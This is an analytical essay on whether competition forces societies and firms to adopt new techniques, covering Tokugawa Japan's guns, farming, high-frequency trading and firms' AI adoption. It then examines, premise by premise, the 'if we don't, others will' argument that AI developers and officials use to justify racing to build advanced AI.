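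The story is largely wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected it since the 1980s because the archives contain many records of guns. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. The "sword hunt" of 1588 did order villagers to give up firearms along with other weapons, but in practice officials mainly cared about who could carry swords, which marked a person's class. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and the next lord gave them back.

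The Japanese did change how they used guns, and they stopped improving them. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals, and lords generally refrained from shooting at villagers. Gun production peaked in the middle of the seventeenth century, after the supposed abandonment, and then fell steeply. The Japanese knew of flintlocks, which make their own spark, from 1643, but kept using matchlocks. Keeping guns but not adopting better ones is a smaller refusal than the one Perrin described, but it is still remarkable for a country ruled by soldiers.

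Japan could let its weapons become outdated because it was protected from military competition both at home and abroad. The shogunate licensed gunsmiths, restricted foreign trade and kept the lords' families in the capital as hostages, so no lord could easily start an arms race. The sea and the lack of a foreign power intent on invasion meant that Japanese forces never had to fight an enemy with better guns. Both protections were necessary, because without the shogunate the lords would probably have kept arming against each other, and with a hostile power nearby the shogunate could not have neglected its weapons.

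Historians disagree about how much of this was deliberate. Alexander Astroth, quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy (2021) in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, argues that the shogunate ended gun-making and innovation on purpose, and that peace had not simply made guns irrelevant. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same government restricted the smiths and kept the peace. If Astroth is right, peace alone was not enough to end gun-making and innovation, and somebody also had to stop the lords from preparing for the next war.

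The protection failed in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, in 1863, and a Western fleet destroyed the Chōshū domain's coastal guns the following year. Both domains had resisted the foreigners but then bought Western arms. The shogunate, too weak to defend the country alone, had to let the lords rearm, which revived the old rivalry at home. In 1868 Satsuma and Chōshū led the overthrow of the shogunate. The new government opened its first railway in 1872, introduced conscription in 1873, and built arsenals and shipyards, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia.

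The five conditions for forced adoption fit these changes well.

| Condition | Civil wars | Tokugawa peace | After 1853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people compare results? | Yes, in battle | Hardly ever | Yes, when foreign ships attacked |
| Did losing do serious harm? | Lords lost their lands and lives | There was little to lose | Independence was at risk |
| Could the weaker side copy? | Yes, within about two years | Yes, but the shogunate restricted it | Yes, with imports and foreign experts |
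| Was there a way out? | Rarely | Yes, behind the sea | No, once steamships came |
| Did an authority restrain the rivals? | No | Yes, inside Japan | No |

But pressure was not enough to make a country succeed. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, points out that reformers in the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Iran and China also tried to overcome their countries' weakness, but only Japan managed to transform its institutions, import Western technology and sustain economic growth. According to a review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*, policymakers across nineteenth-century Asia wanted development, and the Tokugawa period had laid many of the foundations for Japan's. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, suggest that size mattered. In their theory, the Western threat pushed small states clearly towards centralising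 and modernising, but placed conflicting demands on larger ones such as China.

These failures don't refute the theory that a society must adopt the better technique or lose, because China did lose wars and territory. But if Japan's success and China's defeats both support the theory, testing it requires looking for a result that would count against it. That would be a country that refused a better technique, was within reach of stronger rivals, and came to no harm. Tokugawa Japan doesn't qualify, because for most of the period no stronger rival was trying to reach it. Sweden before 1853 is a mild example.

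### Why some techniques take decades to match

A smith could copy a matchlock by taking it apart, but railways and arsenals required engineers, factories and a government able to pay for them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that this difference changes how military competition works. The paper focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, gain uses across the whole economy, and deliver their full benefits only when people change other technologies and ways of working to suit them.

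Electricity is the main case. Practical dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but factories didn't get the full productivity gain until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around individual electric motors. Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Many people were also wrong about how electricity would change war. A magazine in 1911 imagined waves of electricity replacing guns by 1950, but the main military gains came from communications, the control of gunfire, radar and more productive factories.

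Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia's jamming of Japanese radio in 1904 was a pioneering use of electronic warfare, and its military promoted electrification by every means it could. But Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. The Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers.

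Ding and Dafoe test whether Russia was simply backward by comparing its submarines, a much narrower technology, with Britain's. Russia was closer to Britain here, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and some designs as good as any abroad. This is a sensible check, but a single pair of countries can't establish a general rule. The comparison is also imperfect because Russia relied on Germany for its submarine engines.

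Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow the slower pattern. If it kept to electricity's timetable, they wrote, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, raised the possibility that AI developed by private companies would instead spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them. Horowitz also allowed for the opposite outcome if the important military uses were specialised, or if computing power became too expensive for most countries.

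The date in the 2050s now looks too late to plan around. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies take less time to raise productivity. AI can also write software and do some of the engineering needed to put it to use, which dynamos could not. Their distinction between having a technology and being able to use it widely holds up better. A government that obtains a rival's best model still has to train people, connect its systems and persuade its officers, so a rival that is a few months ahead in models is not necessarily as far ahead in military power.

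This weakens the case for matching every release, but it strengthens the case for keeping up in skills and industry. Russia could not build an electrical industry after the war cut off its imports. A country that lets its engineers and factories fall far behind may be unable to catch up when it feels threatened, even if each year of delay looked harmless.

### How long a society can refuse

The pressure to adopt was strongest among Japan's warring lords. They were near each other and often closely matched, battles quickly showed which weapons were better, and any competent smith could copy them. A lord could probably not have refused guns for more than a few years. The pressure is weaker when one power dominates, when distance protects those who refuse, when the technique takes decades to absorb, or when an authority restrains the rivals.

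Sweden put off state railways for over 25 years, and Japan went without better guns for about two centuries, but neither country could choose when its refusal would end. Japan's ended because other countries had built steamships, which the shogunate could not prevent. The shogunate lasted only 15 years after the steamships arrived. Being behind had hardly harmed Japan during the long peace, so it had little warning of how large the gap had become.

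A government that wants to refuse a technique therefore needs to know what is protecting it, whether a rival could take that protection away, and how long catching up would take. Refusing is fairly safe if the government could catch up in two years and would have five years' warning. If catching up would take twenty years, as it might with a general-purpose technology, the government has to start long before the threat is obvious, or keep enough of the skills and industry to catch up faster.

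## Testing the mechanism between firms

Firms offer a clearer test than states because a firm that falls behind usually loses money first, and its accounts show how much. A few figures are enough to work out how much money a firm loses by refusing a better method, and who ends up with the gain when every firm adopts it.

### Marx's workshop

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx used a numerical example to explain the remark about cheap goods in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848). A workshop makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up 6 pence of materials and equipment, and the day's labour costs 60 pence. The owner sells the articles at 12 pence each and has 12 pence left.

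Then one owner finds a way to make 24 articles with the same labour. Each now costs 8.5 pence to make instead of 11. To find buyers for twice as many, the owner cuts the price to 10 pence, which still leaves a profit of 36 pence a day. The extra profit lasts only until the method is in general use. By Marx's calculation each article is then worth 9 pence, and at that price every owner's profit is back to 12 pence a day.

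Marx gives no figures for an owner who keeps the old method, but they can be calculated from the figures he does give. All amounts here are in pence, and all except the price are for one day.

| Workshop | Price | Sales | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, before the change | 12 | 144 | 132 | 12 |
| New method, while it is rare | 10 | 240 | 204 | 36 |
| Old method, matching that price | 10 | 120 | 132 | −12 |
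| New method, once it is general | 9 | 216 | 204 | 12 |
| Old method, once the new one is general | 9 | 108 | 132 | −24 |

The first owner adopts the method to earn an extra 24 pence a day, while the last adopts it to stop losing 24 pence a day. Adopting it only returns the last owner to the profit that everyone made at the start, while buyers pay a quarter less.

Marx derived the 9 pence from his theory that labour-time determines value, which most economists now reject. The mechanism doesn't need that theory. Any price below 11 pence makes the old method unprofitable, and owners who can produce for 8.5 pence have good reason to undercut each other. More seriously, the example leaves out the cost of installing the new method. For every workshop to survive, buyers must also want twice as many articles once the price has dropped by a quarter. Otherwise, some workshops will close even though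 they adopted the new method.

Owners as a group can still gain. Marx points out that if workers live on the article that becomes cheaper, wages can fall too. In his example, a fall in the daily wage from 60 pence to 36 raises the owner's surplus from 12 pence to 36, and this gain lasts after everyone has the method.

### Cochrane's treadmill

People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farmers are in a worse position than Marx's workshop owners. In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane compared their situation to a treadmill. The first farmers to use a better seed or machine cut their costs while the price is still high, and they keep the difference. As others follow, the total harvest grows and the price falls. Farmers who held out now get the low price but still have the old costs, so they must adopt just to survive, or sell their farms. Most of the benefit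 goes to the people who buy the food.

If a harvest 10 per cent larger lowers the price by 20 per cent, farmers as a group earn 12 per cent less for growing more food. But no single farmer's harvest is big enough to affect the price, so each farmer still does better by growing more.

The long-run decline in prices fits this account. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005), from the Canadian institute CAPI, attributes the decline to supply generally growing more than demand. Teigen's *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, a US government report, describes the same process in America and adds that farm incomes fell along with prices. Politicians responded with support programmes that they called temporary but that have lasted more than half a century.

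But it is too strong to say that buyers got all the gains. According to Gardner's *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* (2006), the United States now produces seven times as much farm output as in 1900 with a third of the labour, or about 21 times as much per worker. Real prices have halved. The farms that remained in 2000 were far richer than those of any earlier "golden age", even relative to the rest of the population. But these farms are the survivors, and a farmer deciding whether to buy a tractor in 1950 couldn't know whether the family's farm would be among them.

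The agricultural economist David Debertin complains that studies of farm research usually find high returns for society as a whole but don't examine whether farmers received them. Yet commercial farmers are still among the main political supporters of that research. They may each expect to be early adopters, or they may think foreign farmers will get the new methods anyway.

### The race for speed in share trading

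The treadmill at least makes food cheap, but firms in share trading have spent heavily on a kind of speed that is worth very little to anyone except the fastest firm.

Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00, and a price change in Chicago then shows that the share is worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while other firms try to buy at the old price, which traders call latency arbitrage, or sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first wins, even if they all saw the news at the same moment. If the selling firm has five equally fast rivals, it will cancel in time only about once in six attempts. It therefore protects itself by quoting slightly worse prices to everybody, including pension funds that have no interest in speed.

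Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied gaps between the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the price of a fund that tracks the same index. The median gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the typical profit from a gap hardly changed. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to collect this profit, rather than reducing the profit as it normally would.

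A simplified example shows why the spending continues. Two equally fast firms share £10 million a year from sniping, and either can buy a faster link for £3 million a year. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and clears £7 million, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they spend £6 million between them to remain equally fast, and each clears £2 million instead of the £5 million it would have made if neither had bought it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm still earns more by buying the link, whether or not the other does.

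Ordinary market records don't show the losers of these races, because a failed attempt to trade changes nothing on the exchange's list of offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, got round this by obtaining every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange for trading in the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. For the 100 largest companies, they found an average of 537 races per share per day, about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the exchange processed the later message first because of small random delays in its computers.

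A typical race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of trading in those shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping costs other traders about £53 for every £1 million traded, out of a total trading cost of a little over £300. Ending it would make trading about 17 per cent cheaper. They estimate that the money firms compete for in these races comes to around $5 billion a year across share markets worldwide. That figure is an extrapolation, and it does not measure what firms spend on cables, microwave links and engineers.

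Replacing human traders with computers clearly lowered the cost of trading, so the speed race doesn't show that automating the markets was a mistake. But most of the improvement seems to have come by the mid-2000s. The same technique can therefore be very useful at first and later become mostly a way of taking money from rivals and customers.

### Removing the reward for speed

A trading firm can't end the race by staying slow, because faster firms will snipe its offers. Budish and colleagues propose changing the exchange's rules instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together in a *batch auction*, in which everyone who trades gets the same price.

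This has two effects. First, a firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster gains from it only when news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens one time in 10,000. Second, when several firms react in time, they have to outbid each other, because the exchange no longer gives the bargain to whichever message came first. This pushes the price towards the share's new value and leaves little profit for a sniper. Firms can still use computers, but they now compete on price.

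The obstacle is getting somebody to adopt the rule. According to a16z crypto's description of a talk by Budish, *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, which affects how willing they are to redesign the market. Regulators in several countries have investigated high-speed trading, but in 2021 Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among them about what to do.

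### How firms manage to refuse

Even in this market, many participants stay out of the race. The six most active firms won 82 per cent of the races in London, but slower participants had posted more than half of the offers that racers took. These slower participants can keep posting offers if their prices cover the expected losses, so a firm can sometimes refuse a technique and pass the cost on to its customers.

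In Marx's example, an owner who wants to keep the old method and the old profit must charge 12 pence when everyone else charges 9. That is possible if enough customers will pay a third more for something made in the old way, as some do for handmade shoes. A sole seller can also charge 12 pence, because there is no rival to lose customers to. A law that bans the new method keeps the price at 12 pence for all sellers if it also covers imports. So does a patent on the new method if its owner never uses it, as in Ellul's examples.

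Savings can also let an owner refuse for a while. An owner with £10 (then 2,400 pence) in reserve could lose 24 pence a day for 100 days. That might be long enough to find different customers or lobby for a law, but savings alone wouldn't let the owner refuse forever.

### Do firms adopt AI because their competitors do?

Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether firms copy each other. If every accountancy firm in a town buys the same software, they may be afraid of one another, or they may have noticed that it works. Experiments can help, because researchers can change what a firm believes about its rivals without changing the software.

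Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without borders?*, ran an experiment of this kind in late 2025, as part of a business survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission. They asked executives at 3,316 firms in 12 countries what share of similar firms had invested in AI. On average, the executives' guesses for their own country were 14 percentage points too low. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the survey's actual figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy combined. Firms that got the figures planned to put 10.13 per cent of their investment over the next year into AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33 per cent planned by firms that didn't.

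Firms responded to news about domestic rivals. For each additional percentage point of these rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no detectable effect, even though these countries share a single market. So a firm that blames its AI spending on foreign competitors should be able to show that it loses business to them.

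The experiment is good evidence that firms respond to one another, but weaker evidence that fear is the reason. News that similar firms are investing could also persuade executives that AI is useful. Baumann and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing markets. The response was about twice as strong where many firms shared the market as where a few dominated it, which points to competition, but the estimate for the less concentrated markets is imprecise. The executives also reported plans, which they may not carry out. Their low guesses suggest that many had not yet felt much pressure from rivals' AI, since a firm losing customers to it would probably have known that rivals were using it.

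Other experiments had mixed results. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, gave similar information to about half of roughly 3,000 Italian firms. The information raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, found that German firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had it too, as Marx's innovator would have done.

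Firms under competitive pressure also keep a good deal of freedom over whether and how much to use AI. In an ECB survey at the end of 2025, about 70 per cent of euro area firms used some AI, but only 7 per cent described their use as significant. These firms mostly buy AI rather than build it, so the survey isn't enough to establish how frontier developers respond to one another.

### Adding value or moving it

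It helps to judge a claim of forced adoption by asking whether adoption raises total value or mainly moves it between rivals. An adopter looks better than a firm that refuses in both cases, so the useful comparison is between a world where all the rivals have the technique and one where none does. Marx's new method passes this test, since the same labour makes twice as many articles. Farm machinery also passes, though many farmers lost by it. A trading link that is a few millionths of a second faster fails, because once every firm has one, the same firms are competing for the same money with higher costs.

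Any count of the value a technology adds has to include people outside the competition. A cheaper, dirtier fuel benefits shipping firms and their customers, but it may do more harm than that to people who breathe the smoke. The count should also be of the value added by the next step rather than by the whole technology, since computers improved share trading long before firms began competing to trade microseconds faster.

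The evidence on whether firms gain from using AI is mixed. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that Italian firms became more productive and more profitable after adopting it, and that adopters expected to raise their prices by less than other firms did. That looks like a real gain, and customers may receive part of it. But in *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries, and over 80 per cent reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. Both studies mostly describe older and weaker models than those now on sale.

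The answer affects whether an agreement to hold back would be good. If Marx's workshop owners had all promised to refuse the new method, they would have formed a cartel, and buyers would have kept paying 12 pence for something that could sell for 9. If trading firms all promised to stop buying faster links, they would save money and investors would be no worse off, although only a change in the exchange's rules would end the sniping.

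## Writing the argument out in premises

People who build AI even though they think it is dangerous usually justify this by describing what would happen if they held back. They seldom state every step of the argument, and the steps they leave out vary.

### What the builders have said

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI later that year. Musk was just as worried about DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought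 in 2014. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote, "If they win, it will be really bad news".

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, applied the argument to work he had already done. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted this work because of how people could misuse AI. In a New York Times interview published on 1 May 2023, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

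OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two other founders, gives two reasons for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One is that it would make the world much better. The other is that stopping it would be risky and difficult, because the gains are enormous, the cost of building it falls each year, more and more actors are building it, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on".

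Anthropic gives a different reason for its existence in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which argues that safety researchers have to work on the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. This is a positive reason to build, but it also depends on other developers, because studying these dangers would be much less urgent if nobody else were going to build such systems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, states this condition openly. It calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" and says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

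Dario Amodei's 2026 essays focus more on countries. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. In September, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The November essay rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

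US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about China on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

### The five premises

None of these people states the whole argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. If we refrain, others will build it.
2. Their building it would be at least as bad as our building it.
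3. Our building it does not make matters worse in other ways.
4. If refraining improves nothing, building is permitted.
5. No available joint action would do better.

The conclusion is that we may build the technology. The argument matters to people who would otherwise have a reason not to build it, since someone who thinks it is plainly good for the world can point to its benefits instead.

A developer can use some of the premises without the rest, but then gets a weaker conclusion.

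| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Refraining alone would improve nothing | 1, 2 and 3 |
| We may build for as long as we can't get others to hold back too | 1 to 4 |
| We may build without trying to get others to hold back | 1 to 5 |
| We should build | 1 and 5, a stronger form of 2 in which their building would be worse by more than any harm we add, and a duty to bring about the better result |

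The conclusion that refraining alone would improve nothing is only about results. A doctor could accept that refusing to give a lethal injection would improve nothing, because the execution will go ahead regardless, and still refuse. Premise 4 implies that the doctor has no duty to refuse, and moral philosophers disagree about whether that premise is true.

Premise 2 treats their building the technology and our building it as alternatives. That fits Hinton's case quite well, since another researcher might have made the same discoveries, but it fits a new company badly. Google didn't stop when OpenAI started, so the choice was between having Google in the race and having both companies in it. The argument then depends mostly on premise 3, because another competitor may make everyone hurry.

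Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, writing that it had to avoid letting safety research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei says the company held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. The race started anyway, which supports premise 1 but doesn't show whether Anthropic's later entry made it faster.

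### Four versions of the argument

In the "no difference" version, the technology happens anyway and our part in it changes nothing. This is Hinton's excuse. It holds only if others would build much the same thing at about the same time. Even then, it permits me to do the work but gives me no reason to, since the world would also lose nothing if I resigned. A company that tells recruits and investors how much its work matters can't consistently use this version.

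The "lesser evil" version is that it is better for us to build the technology than for them to. Anthropic's bet and Altman's email about Google are both examples. This version can give a positive reason to build, but only while "we" are better. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20 per cent without a certain company and 17 per cent with it, because the company is careful and others copy it. If the company then drops its precautions to keep up and the risk rises to 23 per cent, it has lost its justification, even though its rivals are as bad as before.

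Altman wanted a better developer to build the technology first. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He explicitly says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Altman's goal required winning the race, but Amodei thinks a developer can do some good by influencing others even from second place.

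In the "self-defence" version, we lose if only the rival has the technology. The rival doesn't have to be wicked or careless, only able and willing to use its advantage against us. People often merge this version with the lesser-evil one when they talk about China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a criticism of Amodei, objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. That goes too far, because a government that represses its own people may also threaten its neighbours. But the criticism is right that the two claims need separate evidence. A government's treatment of its own citizens helps show whether it would be a worse owner of AI, but whether it would attack or coerce us depends on its aims abroad.

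The strength of the argument also depends on how large the advantage would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most work, is much less frightening if AGI doesn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Without such an advantage, the self-defence version supports having the technology too, but not having it first. The paper also separates national self-interest from the moral case for a particular winner. A government can have a selfish reason to race even if its winning wouldn't make the world better off.

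Self-defence also has to account for the danger a weapon poses to its owner. Suppose a government thinks that if it holds back, there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival will dominate it and a 5 per cent chance that somebody will lose control of AI. If it races, those chances become 10 per cent and 20 per cent. Racing lowers the risk of domination by 20 points but raises the risk of losing control by 15, so it is worth doing only if domination would be more than three-quarters as bad as losing control.

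The numbers are invented, but their order of magnitude isn't absurd. Curi and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, his statement would give no weight to the risk of losing control.

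The "inevitability" version is that no one can stop the technology. OpenAI's founders came close to this in 2023, when they wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. But if surveillance might work, the technology is not strictly inevitable. The founders' real claim is that stopping it would require unacceptable measures, and other people could find those measures acceptable. In the same document, they propose that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. The two positions are consistent, since people may be able to slow a technology they cannot stop.

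If a technology is coming whatever anyone does, that is also no reason for us to build it, because it will arrive without us. The argument in Altman's 2015 email therefore needed a further premise, that someone other than Google should build it first.

### From "each could" to "someone will"

That many organisations could build a technology doesn't imply that one of them will. Any adult in a village could burn down the church, yet it may stand for 500 years. At least one organisation must also have a reason to build the technology and face nothing strong enough to hold it back. OpenAI's founders gave a reason, the size of the gains. But falling costs and a growing number of builders are mostly evidence that organisations are able to build it.

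The argument is stronger when there are many rivals. If ten developers each have a 20 per cent chance of building something that we decline to build, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is about 89 per cent. But rivals rarely decide independently. A law, a frightening accident or a leading developer's decision to hold back can affect them all. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance would be only 20 per cent.

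The meaning of "it" can also change during the argument. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the cost of a model of a given intelligence was falling about fourfold a year, while spending on the smartest models was rising about tenfold. At those rates, if the best model costs $1 billion now, an equally capable one would cost about $60 million in two years, and the best model by then would cost $100 billion. Very few organisations could build that new model, even if plenty might be able to build the old one. The falling cost of the last model therefore doesn't show a developer that others will train the next one.

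### Who the others are

People who argue "if we don't, others will" have meant different others. Altman meant Google in 2015, while OpenAI's founders meant more or less anyone. Anthropic's constitution refers to developers less focused on safety, Amodei's September essay refers to authoritarian powers, and Bessent means the Chinese. Each of these can be reasonable to worry about, but the argument's premises must all be true of the same others.

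Suppose an American developer argues that others will build the next model, that they would do it worse, and that no agreement could restrain them. If the others are American competitors, they will quite possibly build it, but it isn't obvious that they would do it worse, and Congress could restrain all of them. If the others are the Chinese government, the developer may have a better case that they would use AI badly and be hard to restrain. But if one American company stopped building models, most of its customers and staff would probably go to other American companies. The developer can make the argument look complete by thinking of its American competitors when it says others will build the model (premise 1), and of China when it says they would do it worse (premise 2) and couldn't be restrained (premise 5).

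In the 2025 talk, Amodei said one could imagine laws restraining companies in the United States and allied democracies, but it was hard to imagine two racing countries slowing down significantly. The September plan also separates agreements between companies from agreements between governments, so a reader can check which kind each claim about rivals bears on. For example, the difficulty of trusting China is a poor reason for American companies to reject common safety standards that would slow them by no more than their lead over China.

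*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the harsher view that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States, and that many people who talk about a race with China stand to benefit from it. But Chinese competitors do exist. Amodei said in 2025 that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company able to match the engineering of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

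The meaning of "we" can also shift. Bessent was talking about the United States. Even if the United States can't pause, one of its companies might be able to, because the others could still keep the country ahead.

### When every rival uses the argument

Altman wanted to build AI because Google might build it first. By July 2023 Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy (2023) reported that they were therefore racing each other to build a superintelligence that served human interests. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over what Coxon saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

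Suppose each of two developers would hold back if it were confident that the other would. If both expect the other to build, both build, and each can truthfully say that it is building because the other is. If both expect the other to hold back, both hold back. Their expectations prove correct in either case. Because the outcome depends on what the developers expect, Premise 1, "if we don't, others will," is true in the first case and false in the second.

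Premise 1 can still be true, since a developer's rivals may have already decided to build. But if they decided to because of what the developer was doing, it can't treat their decision as independent of its own actions. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country has no urgent need to race if its rivals, such as China, aren't planning to build AGI rapidly. A planner in Beijing could reason the same way about the United States, and would find Bessent's statement that it can't pause discouraging. When an official publicly says that restraint is impossible, the other side gains evidence for its own premise 1.

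Premise 2 has a different problem when every developer uses it. If five developers each say they are more careful than the other four, at most one is right. An outsider who knew nothing else about them would have no reason to give any one of them more than a one in five chance of being right. They could all be right only if they were comparing themselves with someone outside the group, such as a reckless newcomer who would replace any of them. So a developer that appeals to the lesser evil should say exactly who would replace it.

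Unlike the lesser-evil argument, the self-defence argument can be right for both sides at once. Each of two countries may be in danger if only the other has powerful AI. The situation is harder to get out of when both are right.

### The same premises as a case for joint restraint

Suppose we drop premise 5 and assume that a joint limit would be better than racing, and that enough rivals would accept one. Premises 1 to 3 may still be true, so refraining alone may still be useless, but they are now reasons to seek the joint limit. If others will build whatever we don't, the limit has to cover them, and covering them is even more important if they would build it more dangerously than we would.

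Developers have used their worries about rivals to argue both for building AI and for restraint. In his September essay, Amodei says that not building AI hands it to authoritarian powers, and he also proposes pacing. Altman responded to the calls for pacing by backing independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

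The dispute is therefore largely about premise 5, which combines two claims: that joint restraint would be no better even if it happened, and that it can't happen. Askell and colleagues nearly concede that joint restraint would be better when they write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic's bet therefore depends on the claim that such coordination isn't available at present. They also say that Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions regardless, so they don't offer its rivals' behaviour as a complete excuse.

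Premise 5 can also be true of one joint action and false of another. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but thinks a coordinated slowdown is desirable and worth attempting. So "they would never agree to stop" is not a reason to reject a proposal for a yearly limit or common safety tests.

Whether an agreement is available also depends partly on the people who say it isn't. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI, finds that Altman assumes throughout his testimony that AI is inevitable, though he never says so outright. Senator Richard Blumenthal responded to calls for a pause by saying "I don't think it's going to happen". This forecast was reasonable, and one senator can't stop AI around the world. But Blumenthal belonged to a body that could have slowed the companies testifying before it, so his forecast was partly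 about how he himself would vote.

Bessent's reason for not pausing is conditional in the same way. If the United States can't pause because China won't, then a verifiable Chinese offer to pause would remove the reason. Anyone who gives this reason should be able to say whether they would accept such an offer and what they have done to find out whether they could get one.

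## Testing the claim that others will do it

The claim that others will build a technology if we don't is a forecast about what particular people will do. Builders usually have to make this forecast while their rivals' plans are secret. Historians can now compare the forecasts behind several mid-twentieth-century weapons programmes with what the rivals were doing, and some forecasts were much more accurate than others.

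### A procedure

Someone who wants to test the premise can take five steps.

1. Name the rivals. "The Germans" is too vague if only one ministry could pay for the work.
2. Check their intent. Budgets, orders and hiring are better evidence than speeches, since a rival may boast to frighten us or keep quiet to hide a programme.
3. Check their means. Find out what is scarcest, such as uranium, computer chips or engineers, and whether the rivals have enough of it.
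4. Estimate the delay. Ask how much later they would finish than we would, and whether they would finish the same thing.
5. Ask how the estimate could be wrong. Find out who made it, what they gain if people believe it, and what observation would change it.

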